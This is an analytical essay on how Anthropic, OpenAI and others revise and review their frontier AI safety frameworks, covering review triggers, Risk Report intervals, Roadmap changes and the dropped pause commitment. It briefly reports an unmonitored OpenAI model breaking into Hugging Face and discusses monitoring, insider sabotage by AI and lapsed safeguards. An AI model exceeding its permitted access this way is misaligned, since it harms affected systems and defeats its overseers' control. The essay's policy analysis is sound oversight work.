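Two later events fit his explanation. In September 2026, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, when the company believed it could provide the necessary safeguards within weeks. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI R&D threshold, after the rewrite had removed the implied duty to pause. Both companies could admit to a dangerous capability without having to stop for years. But the models had also become more capable, and Anthropic had reworded its threshold several times, so the lighter consequences may have had little to do with the admissions.

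### Who decides what is achievable

Karnofsky concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and likely to remain worthwhile if circumstances change. He compares this to a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record. For the roadmap, Anthropic asked the people who would do the work whether a goal was feasible. It also asked when it might regret committing to the goal.

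Committing only to achievable goals lets a company choose its own standard, because what is achievable depends on how much delay and expense the company will accept. Protection against state-backed thieves was out of reach at Anthropic's existing pace of development, but Karnofsky describes slowing down as a way to achieve it. He rejects that option because he expects competitors to carry on and thinks a lone pause would persuade few people of the danger. He may be right, but this judgement about competition and politics doesn't make the lower target safe.

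Anthropic's record on its roadmap goals gives some idea of how the approach works in practice:

| Goal | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start long-shot security projects | Two under way by April |
| Finish the first phase of those projects | Postponed by four and a half months, then "broadly achieved" |
| Report on how keeping data differently could improve safeguards | Finished in March, with no new goal to follow it |
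| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Met in July |
| Match the bug bounties with internal red-teaming | Met before the January 2027 deadline |
| Make sure Claude follows its constitution | Partly done, then retired |
| Make broad security improvements | Due in July 2027 |

A company could get a record like this by choosing its targets well or by choosing easy ones. Anthropic set the goals, changed some of them and judged the results. It counted the first phase of the security projects as broadly achieved, although it had put aside the matching physical security measures in favour of other work.

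The red-teaming goal is the most convincing because it is measured against outsiders' results. Anthropic ran its automated system on eight questions from the bounties, against three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other.

Karnofsky also predicted in February that no frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's two-week pause six months later is a partial counterexample. The pause was short and came just after a serious break-in at the company. But one of OpenAI's stated reasons was that Astra might have crossed a threshold in the company's framework, and OpenAI stopped some work while it tried to meet a stricter standard.

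A company can reduce the conflict by publishing both the level of safety it thinks the risk demands and the next step it can realistically take. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, does roughly this. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and treats full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, as a long-term aim. Karnofsky's rewrite likewise separates its recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans. Publishing both lets outsiders see how far a company's plans fall short, but it doesn't oblige the company to close the gap.

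### A check that found nothing new

One roadmap goal concerned Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic looked for conflicts with the constitution in a representative sample of the data and rewards used to shape a model's behaviour after its initial training. It found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so it stopped running the check routinely. It recently repeated the check on a sample of training data, and again nothing came up.

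Whether such a check is wasteful depends on more than its findings. Suppose *p* is the chance that the data contain a problem the other reviews have missed, *d* the chance that the extra check would catch it, *L* the harm this would prevent, and *C* the cost of the check, in the same units as the harm. The check is worth running if:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

If a check finds nothing new, errors may be rare (low *p*), so the data are fine and the existing reviews work. Or the check may be bad at detecting errors (low *d*), and a better one is needed. Staff can tell which by planting known errors in the sample and counting how many the check catches.

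Sample size also matters. If staff examine *n* randomly chosen items and find no problems, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 clean items, up to 1 per cent of the data could still be flawed, or 10,000 items in a set of a million. This assumes the check catches every flaw in the sample. Anthropic's roadmap gives no sample size and doesn't mention planted errors, so readers can't tell how reassuring the results are.

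Another of Anthropic's checks has a more informative record. The company now attaches a digital signature to all its internal token traffic to verify that nobody has tampered with its models' output. This check has so far found one fault, which was extremely rare and harmless. Finding it had little practical benefit, but it showed that the system can detect something.

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and Constantin reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed this on underestimating what the model could do. Monitoring that model might well have found nothing wrong before July. It would still have been worth doing, because the possible harm was large and OpenAI was wrong about how likely it was.

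Anthropic's decision seems reasonable if its other reviews look for the same problems. A second check is most valuable when it uses different methods or people, because it can catch what the first one misses. Repeating the check occasionally, as Anthropic did, keeps some of the protection for much less money. The argument for dropping the check gets weaker if the company starts using a new source of data, because the earlier results came from different material.

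### One company, several frameworks

A company may have to comply with its own framework, one or more joint pledges, a technical standard and the law. These require much of the same work but often define terms differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for the new laws, overlaps with its Preparedness Framework but may define catastrophic risk differently. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it also depends on how much computing power went into a model.

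In principle, a model could therefore fall under one document and not the other. A large model without dangerous abilities could exceed the legal threshold for computing power but stay below every capability threshold, while a smaller model with a dangerous skill could cross a capability threshold but not the legal one. Staff have to classify each model twice and describe the same tests in different terms. Whenever OpenAI revises one framework, they also have to check that the other still matches.

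There seem to be no published figures for the staff hours this takes. The number of documents is a poor substitute, because one set of test results can be used in several documents with little extra work. Duplication becomes a larger burden when each framework requires its own tests, or when two frameworks set conflicting priorities for staff. Karnofsky gave conflicting priorities as a reason for not keeping Anthropic's old requirements alongside the new roadmap. Teams would have had one plan based on what was feasible and another based on what would make the risk very low, and would not have known which to work on first.

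Overlap can be useful if two groups examine a model independently, because one may catch what the other misses. Two documents based on the same test don't provide this check, since any mistake in the test will appear in both. A company can avoid much of the duplicate work by keeping one set of evidence and recording which requirement each result meets. Where definitions differ, it can often run one test that satisfies the stricter one.

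## When a framework or risk assessment is reviewed

A company that keeps one set of evidence for all its frameworks still has to decide when to renew that evidence and when to reconsider the frameworks themselves. People call both a review. Reviewing a framework means checking whether it still covers the right dangers and sets its thresholds in the right places. Repeating the risk assessment means applying the existing framework to the company's current models.

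A company can test its models regularly and still neglect to review its framework, or do the reverse. Under its first policy, Anthropic tested its models every three months. A year later, the company decided that the policy's threshold for autonomous replication called for the wrong safeguards, a problem that more frequent tests would not have revealed. Similarly, a company that rewrites a threshold doesn't know whether a model meets it until someone compares the model with the new wording.

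In 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy much more often than it reported on risk. After rewriting the policy in February, it released four more versions, each 27 to 43 days after the last, while its two Risk Reports came about six months apart. Between the reports it reworded its thresholds for AI R&D and for new biological and chemical weapons, so anyone comparing the two sets of ratings has to allow for changes in the thresholds as well as in the models. Anthropic could avoid this problem by rating its models under the old wording one last time whenever it adopts new wording.

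A review trigger is a date, measured change or event that requires an organisation to review its framework or a risk assessment. Most frameworks combine several triggers because each kind has different weaknesses.

### Calendar dates

A date is the easiest review trigger to check, since nobody has to judge whether a model has become "significantly" better. In 2024, for example, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late and could state exactly how far it had missed the deadline.

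A fixed review date can arrive before the work is ready. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and at least every three months. The three-month limit accounted for the improvements developers make to a model after its main training run. In October 2024 the company kept the fourfold trigger but allowed six months of such improvements to accumulate before requiring new tests. Anthropic said the shorter cycle had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

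This is easy to believe. If a round of tests takes six weeks, a team on a three-month cycle spends 24 weeks a year running tests, while a team on a six-month cycle spends 12 and has another 12 for designing harder tests. But Anthropic gave no figures for how long its rounds took, and it seems never to have published a comparison of its tests before and after the change. The longer interval was also more convenient for Anthropic, so its explanation would be more persuasive with evidence that the tests improved.

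Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Since July 2026, each report has described the company's models and activities as of a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this date so that staff would not have to work last-minute developments into a long document. As in 2024, it accepted slightly older information in return for more thorough work.

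### How much can change between reviews

Whether six months is too long depends on how fast the models change. If some measure of ability doubles every *d* months, then over *T* months it grows by a factor of:

2^(*T*/*d*)

The measure could be the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, counted in the time a human would need. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of software engineering and related research tasks, in which the longest tasks that the best systems could complete in half of their attempts went from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August. That is at least a threefold rise in seven months, or about 1.6 doublings, so each doubling took at most about 4.4 months, which can reasonably be rounded to four.

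| Time since the data | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3x | 1.7x | 2.8x |
| 6 months | 1.7x | 2.8x | 8x |
| 7 months | 1.8x | 3.4x | 11x |
| 12 months | 2.8x | 8x | 64x |

The seven-month row matters because a Risk Report's data can be 30 days old when the report is published. If the next report comes six months later, the data are about seven months old by the time they are replaced. With a four-month doubling time, the measure grows 3.4-fold in those seven months.

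Anthropic's August 2026 report could come close to this limit. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), from the Russian outlet iXBT, gives the report's coverage date as 15 July and its publication date as 14 August, 30 days later. If Anthropic publishes the next report on the last permitted day, 14 February 2027, the information in the August report will be 214 days old.

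Outside review adds another delay. METR published its review of the August report's section on automated R&D on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. By then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two newer unreleased models, one in August or September and the other in September or October. Similarly, METR (2026) did not publish its review of the February report until 8 May.

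When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review, the company asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. That looks short for an in-depth review. METR spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although it was also preparing a separate assessment of the pace of the company's research.

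The formula gives a rough idea of how different the models may be from the ones in the last assessment, but it doesn't measure how dangerous they are. A system that can finish software tasks 3.4 times as long is not 3.4 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. Its biology skills may hardly have changed, or it may have crossed the one threshold that matters. Task length also leaves out safeguards, which can improve or fail between assessments.

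The value of *d* isn't constant either, since benchmark progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. A six-month interval there now contains about as much benchmark progress as a year used to. This doesn't mean that *d* has fallen from four months to two, because benchmark scores and task length are different measures.

A company could also calculate its review interval from the growth it is willing to accept between assessments. If it wants a new assessment before the measure has grown by a factor of *G*, the longest interval it can allow is *d* × log₂*G*. If *d* is four months and *G* is two, that is four months. The company would still have to choose *G*, but it could then give a reason for its interval that others could dispute.

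### Measured rises in ability

A capability trigger automatically adjusts to the pace of progress. In Anthropic's illustration, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so a fourfold rise takes about 7.6 months and a six-month deadline would arrive first. If the pace doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and would reach the fourfold trigger every 3.8 months, before the deadline. A company that holds a review at whichever comes first has some protection against both slow and fast progress.

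But the trigger works only if the company measures the right thing. AI models improved in 2025 largely without bigger training runs, so a trigger based only on training compute would have missed much of the improvement that a scheduled review would have caught.

Someone also has to notice the rise in ability. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic has sometimes recognised an acceleration only afterwards, and that the company's share prospectus warns this could happen again. A missed rise is harder to spot than a missed deadline because it can stay hidden until someone runs the right test.

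Anthropic's present policy uses capability triggers to fill the gaps between Risk Reports. It owes the public a separate analysis of a single model in two situations:

- It releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated R&D significantly greater than those of every model it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

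Each released model can become the baseline for judging the next, because a system card counts as a public analysis. Five releases that are each 20 per cent better than the last add up to a 2.5-fold improvement, though no single step looks significant. This does little harm if every system card examines the risks properly, but if the cards are superficial, the company's models can improve a great deal without a full analysis.

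Anthropic has also used a fixed baseline, against which small improvements add up and eventually trigger a report. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded that one. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

The weak point for internal models is that the 30 days run from when Anthropic "determines" that a model poses significantly greater risks, which may be well after staff start using it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses an unreleased "Model 2", but the two newer models that METR describes finished training after the report's coverage date. Whether either of them required a separate analysis depended on how Anthropic rated its risks. The next Risk Report must review any decision to use such a model internally, which should discourage careless ratings, though the review comes after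 the decision has been made.

Zinner quotes an earlier version of the prospectus in which Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its AI R&D threshold. On 10 November, the company announced that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. But the duty to publish within 30 days applies to a model already in internal use, so the current policy allows Anthropic to announce that it has met its most serious threshold without starting the 30-day period.

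### Events

An event trigger ties a review to something the company does or discovers. The most detailed set is in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, which METR updated in November 2025. METR wrote it mainly to illustrate how a developer could follow the European Union's code of practice, and says that it is not a recommendation. The imaginary developer runs quick, possibly automated tests at several points:

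- at each doubling of effective compute
- after each phase of training that follows the main run
- before it gives more teams access to the model
- before it gives the model new tools or other abilities
- before it uses the model for significant internal operations
- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

It carries out a full assessment before release and whenever the model, what the model can access, or the assumptions behind the decision to accept the risk change materially.

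The two tiers are a good solution to the problem Anthropic had in 2024. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it doubles about every 3.8 months, and if it grows 81-fold, about every 1.9 months. Running a full round of tests that often would leave little time for anything else. Staff can instead use a quick test to decide whether they need the full round. This works only if the quick tests are still informative, and several of Anthropic's no longer are.

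The tests before wider access, new tools and significant internal operations have an advantage over scheduled reviews because they happen before the developer takes the step. A quarterly review might reveal in March that a model received dangerous tools in January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law on the same principle. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally.

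An event can start a review only if someone knows about it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons were not working on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 contractors held 133 million conversations there. According to iXBT, a setting meant only for Anthropic's own staff had switched off both blocking and logging, so none of its monitoring systems recorded the traffic.

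Anthropic published its first Risk Report during those 11 months and did not consider the platforms as a source of risk. The calendar trigger led the company to produce a report, but the people writing it didn't know about the gap. After discovering it, Anthropic had one of its models search the conversations. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as suspicious, and the company found no clear malicious use. It also said the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. The blogger at ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

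iXBT dates the discovery to April, and the Risk Report that described it appeared in August. Under Anthropic's current policy, a failed safeguard does not call for a separate public analysis, because both off-cycle triggers concern more capable models. The company generally reports such departures in its next Risk Report. METR's example would probably have required a new assessment straight away, since a filter that turns out to be off undermines the assumptions behind the last one. Adding "discovery of a serious safeguard failure" to the list would cost Anthropic little in a normal year.

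Events inside a company are even harder for outsiders to see. Anthropic said in November 2026 that after training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. It wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A pause like this leaves time for an assessment. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside can tell when the pause begins, and that Anthropic decides which work is exempt as safety research. The first objection applies to any trigger that depends on a date only the company knows. A company could partly address it by letting an outside evaluator record when training ended and when the research began.

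### Intervals in frameworks, standards and law

Some of these intervals now have legal force. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the logic of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The interval matters because it determines how old the evidence can be when a public body gets it.

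| Framework, standard or law | When the rules come up for review | When the risk assessment comes up again |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP v3.4 | No fixed interval | Risk Report every 3–6 months, plus separate analyses of markedly riskier models |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 | At least once a year | For each new frontier release, and when a significant change makes the old assessment inapplicable |
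| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework v3 | At least once a year, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework or how well staff follow it | When an update brings meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance |
| EU code of practice | At least once a year, or after material changes | Before release, after material changes, and at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
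| California, SB 53 | At least once a year | At each new or substantially modified frontier model; summaries on internal use go to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Formal review with public input by 2028 | Each organisation sets its own frequency |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | At least every five years | At planned intervals, and when significant changes are proposed |

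The usual maximum interval between reviews of a frontier framework is a year. If the measure of ability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. That interval is tolerable for rules that age slowly, such as who approves a release, but much too long for a list of tests. The European code's six-month interval for the assessment itself is closer to what is needed, and reviews triggered by material changes should catch most of what happens in between.

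A company can fulfil a duty to review its framework without changing it. OpenAI's newest labelled version dates from April 2025, so a review was due by April 2026. The company may have done one and left the text unchanged. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026, which at least suggests that an earlier review could have found something to change. ISO, by contrast, publishes the year it last reviewed and confirmed a standard, even if nothing changed. An AI company could do the same in one line on its website.

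METR's example lists the exceptions to the European six-month rule. A developer can skip the assessment if the model and its uses haven't changed since its last report to the EU's AI Office, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk. These exceptions save a lot of pointless work, but the one for an imminent successor is the riskiest because releases get delayed. If a developer skips an assessment in May because it plans to release a new model in June, then delays that model until September, the public is left using a system with an expired assessment. The developer could prevent this by doing the postponed assessment as soon as the month runs out.

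The long review intervals for NIST and ISO are less of a problem than they seem. Applying the formula to ISO's five-year interval gives about 33,000-fold growth in the measure, but the trend is too short to extend that far. ISO/IEC 42001 has no capability tests to go out of date, and it leaves each organisation to plan how often it assesses risks. The standard can therefore stay valid for five years, but a company could follow it and still test its models too rarely.

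### Living guidelines

Medicine has an alternative to periodic review, called a living guideline. A standing team continually searches for new evidence, often every month, and changes a recommendation as soon as the evidence justifies it. In 2020, Australia's National COVID-19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce updated its treatment guideline weekly because new trial results were arriving quickly.

The team has to keep working even when nothing changes. Shojania's 100 systematic reviews give a rough idea of how much effort that takes. Within two years, 23 of them showed a signal that they needed updating. Monthly searches on all 100 over that period would have meant 2,400 searches, of which about one in a hundred would have found a first signal. The team would also have had to screen the results of every search and keep experts available to judge them. Guideline developers therefore usually reserve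 the method for important questions where the evidence is still uncertain and new studies are likely.

Several questions about frontier models meet those conditions, and a monthly search would probably turn up something useful far more often than in medicine. But updating an entire 186-page Risk Report every month would bring back the problem that led Anthropic to abandon its three-month cycle. A company could instead keep only the fast-changing parts current, such as the list of models in internal use, the state of each safeguard and the latest test results, and leave its threat models and overall conclusions for the half-yearly report. Bengio and colleagues similarly added shorter "Key Updates" between annual editions of the International AI Safety Report.

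Even a continuously updated risk assessment needs fixed, dated versions for reviewers to examine. METR's work at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and a document that changed weekly would have gone through about 11 versions in that time.

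## How changes are approved, recorded and judged

Dated versions also let outsiders see what a company has changed. The company will probably describe every change as an improvement, so outsiders need a way to tell whether an update was necessary or just convenient for the company.

### The steps of a controlled change

Change control means altering a document only through fixed steps that leave a record. For a safety framework, there are six:

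1. Someone with the authority to do so proposes new wording.
2. Someone else approves it, ideally a person or body that gains nothing from a looser rule.
3. The company sets an effective date, which settles which version applies to which model.
4. It publishes a redline, a copy that marks every change from the previous version.
5. It gives a reason for each change that affects what staff have to do.
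6. It keeps the old version where anyone can find it.

Readers need the redline because a company that publishes only its reasons can choose which changes to explain. They also need the reasons, so that they don't have to guess why a sentence was removed.

Anthropic has committed to most of these steps. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic must record the differences in a changelog and publish the new version on or before its effective date, so the public may first see a change on the day it takes effect.

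Under this rule the Trust can advise against a change but can't block it. Since April 2026, however, Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval to select outside reviewers. Anthropic has also promised to keep past versions of its Roadmap online. Its promise for the policy itself, the more important document, covers only the current version, though it has published the old ones as well.

OpenAI's leadership has the final say on changes to its framework. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. According to OpenAI, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may also oversee decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient. Google DeepMind seems not to have published who must approve changes to its framework.

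### Telling an update from a retreat

Four questions help to separate a technical update from a retreat:

- Did the duty shrink? This means comparing what the company had to do before with what it has to do now, whatever it calls the change.
- Was the duty about to apply? A company gains most from loosening a rule just before the rule would have cost it something.
- What evidence did the company give? A failed attempt or a test result counts for more than an argument it could have made at any time.
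- What replaced the old duty? A good replacement protects against the same danger, and outsiders can tell whether the company is keeping to it.

One bad answer doesn't prove that a company is backing away from its commitments. Anthropic, for example, had a good technical reason for dropping its 1 per cent rule for elicitation, even though the change reduced its duty. Suspicious timing can also be innocent, since staff often discover that a rule is badly written only when they first have to apply it.

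### The promise to define the next level in advance

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its fourth safety level, by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would write the next rules before it had a finished model waiting for release. Anthropic dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, just over seven weeks before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

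Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company still hadn't publicly defined ASL-4. Anthropic replied that its current policy did define capability thresholds for that level. But the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to that level, and these were missing.

Anthropic's reason for the change was that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, so defining a whole level in advance would add needless complexity. This is plausible, because a model might be far more advanced in biology than in AI research. But Anthropic could have promised early-warning tests for each threshold separately, so its reason explains why it reorganised the promise but not why it gave up the tests.

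Anthropic replaced its old promise with a commitment to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it adopted a new set of safeguards. That could be useful, but the company can reconsider the list without writing any new tests.

Anthropic recorded the change, but Obsolete found it mentioned explicitly only in a redline linked from the version history page, not in the main history itself. When asked about the promise, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the change under March 2025. The spokesperson's answer therefore suggested that the promise had lapsed seven months before the release, rather than seven weeks.

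The loss of the early-warning tests was a retreat, in my reading of the four answers taken together?

### Sophisticated insiders

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard has not covered sophisticated or state-controlled insiders since 14 May 2025. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", a much smaller group. Anthropic loosened the standard eight days before it activated its ASL-3 safeguards and had to meet it.

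Anthropic argued that jailbreaks were the more likely route to a weapons disaster. For automated AI research, the danger it had in mind was a model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

Both arguments are reasonable, but Anthropic offered no new evidence for them. It could have made them in October 2024, when it had already clarified which attackers the standard covered. Karnofsky's account of staff disagreeing about insiders suggests that the text was still unclear, and a company should settle such a question before it claims to comply. Anthropic settled it in the way that was easier to comply with and did not replace the protection it removed. The practical loss may have been small if jailbreaks were the greater danger, but the timing and the lack of a replacement make the change look more like a retreat than an update.

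### What version 3.0 removed and added

The February 2026 rewrite was much larger. GovAI compared it with the earlier policy:

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever the required protections weren't ready | Promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own commitment at higher levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
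| Models that can do an entry-level researcher's work | Anthropic had to argue that it had made the risks acceptable | No separate threshold |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | New category |
| Overall risk | System cards, without an overall assessment | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future safeguards | Broad standards, partly undefined | A Roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

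Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. The cuts mainly affected its commitments for more capable models.

Three of Anthropic's commitments now depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similarly strong argument, it will also delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Finally, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

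Neither promise to delay applies if several companies are equally advanced and one of them has weak safeguards, which is roughly the situation that worries Anthropic most. The company also admits that it often will not have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic's earlier policy was also conditional. According to GovAI, Anthropic reserved the right in 2023 to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for disaster. The second version of the policy extended this exception to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has instead started from a lower standard, which it will raise if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

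### The arguments over version 3.0

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. As Karnofsky described, the earlier policy had also given staff a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold.

GovAI accepts that the collective action problem is real but objects that, without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. It also argues that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments because it would have been costly. A Risk Report in which the company calls the danger unacceptably high, then explains why it is going ahead anyway, probably won't get the same reaction.

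Trust is another concern, because many people had thought the pause commitment was binding and Anthropic did little to correct them. Other companies might also copy the weaker commitments without copying the Risk Reports.

GovAI also thinks Anthropic could have promised more on its own. It could have set a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. Neither commitment would have put the company far behind its rivals, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

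After an initially negative reaction, GovAI came to a more favourable view. It reasons that Anthropic had three options. Anthropic could keep its commitment to pause and follow through, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to play down the risk. Or it could openly drop the commitment and publish more about its decisions. GovAI prefers the third option because a promise that a company won't keep adds little safety.

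This is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty but a weaker defence of the change. The duty clearly shrank, and it may have been close to applying. Earlier that month, Anthropic had needed uncomfortably subjective judgements to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the next AI R&D threshold. Anthropic's evidence was largely a forecast, because it acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The measures that replaced the duty also serve a different purpose. The public can learn from a Risk Report that a model is dangerous, but the report doesn't oblige anyone to stop using the model.

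Version 3.0 therefore weakened Anthropic's commitment to pausing. Anthropic explained this change openly and partly made up for it with better reporting. It did not explain in the new policy why it had removed radiological and nuclear risks. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may no longer have expected these risks to be catastrophic, but this is a guess.

### Smaller revisions with larger effects

Some of Anthropic's later revisions of version 3.0 made the policy stricter. For example, the Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must acknowledge any redactions it makes.

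Anthropic loosened other rules and explained why. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance would see the unredacted Risk Report. Since July, Anthropic has had to share it with at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it wanted to protect very sensitive information as the company grew. The change has a drawback, because Anthropic relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much.

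Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each Risk Report. By version 3.4, the company had to seek "comprehensive internal feedback", but no longer had to get it from separate reviewers. The April changelog mentions a revision to how the company uses internal feedback, but describes that month's changes as mostly clarifications.

The duty to publish an analysis of a risky internal model within 30 days also became narrower. In version 3.0 it covered significant additional risks in any of the policy's categories, including chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 limits it to misalignment and automated R&D, so a large jump in an internal model's weapons knowledge would no longer start the 30-day period. A decent argument for this change is that outsiders can't misuse an internal model unless they steal it, but Anthropic didn't give that argument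 in its changelog. In the May entry, it wrote only that it "refines" its approach to these updates.

### Twelve changes to Anthropic's Roadmap

The Roadmap has its own log. Anthropic recorded twelve changes between 2 April and 19 October 2026, which fall into six groups according to their main effect:

| Type of change | Number | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 5 | Starting long-shot security projects; the data retention report; the roadmap for policymakers; the first phase of the security projects; automated red-teaming |
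| Postponed | 1 | The first phase of the security projects |
| Reworded | 1 | When to update Claude's public constitution |
| Retired | 2 | Further goals on data retention; upholding Claude's constitution |
| Added | 2 | Data-centre and platform security; two policy proposals |
| Corrected | 1 | A mistyped deadline |

Anthropic itself judged which entries were "met", and some were more clear-cut than others. The company finished its data retention report on 29 March and promised to announce within six weeks whether it would set a further goal. On 5 May, five days before the deadline, it announced that it wouldn't. This kept the promise but left one goal fewer. Anthropic said that other internal processes would keep the work moving, but outsiders can't check this.

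Anthropic announced the postponement ten days before the original deadline and named the work that would take priority. It reported on the first phase on 19 October, nearly three weeks after the new deadline, but did not say when it had finished that phase.

Anthropic had planned to publish changes to Claude's constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal update. Under new wording, which it described as a clarification, the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the changed text. Anthropic has a fair reason to wait, because the public version then describes a model that people are using instead of an internal draft. But readers may see changes months later than under the old wording. If Anthropic changed the constitution on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 June, the public text would have been due on 1 April under the old wording but would be due on 30 August under the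 new one, five months later.

Anthropic retired its constitution goal on 19 October, 22 days before it announced that it had met its AI R&D threshold. The timing matters because the policy says Anthropic will carry out systematic alignment assessments at that threshold. Anthropic still does these assessments and publishes the results, but the Roadmap currently has no alignment goal with a deadline. Comprehensive monitoring of the company's internal AI development, one of the main protections for the same threshold, has a target date of 1 January 2027, so Anthropic reached the threshold before that protection was due.

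In the Roadmap, Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't achieve it. None of the log's twelve entries gives that as a reason. The company may have kept its word, but readers can't confirm this from the log, because "we chose other priorities" and "we couldn't do it in time" can describe the same missed deadline. Anthropic could make the log more informative by recording how much of the work it had finished when it changed each goal.

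### A delay that no rule required

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would start pre-training its next frontier model in January instead of November. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Mathur reports that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet before starting, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

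Anthropic may extend the six-week delay if the work hasn't produced adequate results by January, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. The company had also postponed some model launches and the full internal deployment of an advanced model, while smaller-scale research continued.

Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to have required any of this. Its promise to delay when it is ahead applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, but Amodei puts the gap between leading US companies at only a few months. The other promise applies only if all the relevant competitors have strong protections, and there is little sign that Anthropic believed they did. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it could keep that promise by giving a pause any thought at all.

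The delay is good evidence that a developer will sometimes slow down without a binding rule, even when it has had no safety incident. Karnofsky had doubted in February that any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own, and a six-week delay is substantial when rivals are only months behind. But he had also thought the old policy might require a pause of several years at higher thresholds, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would have accepted one.

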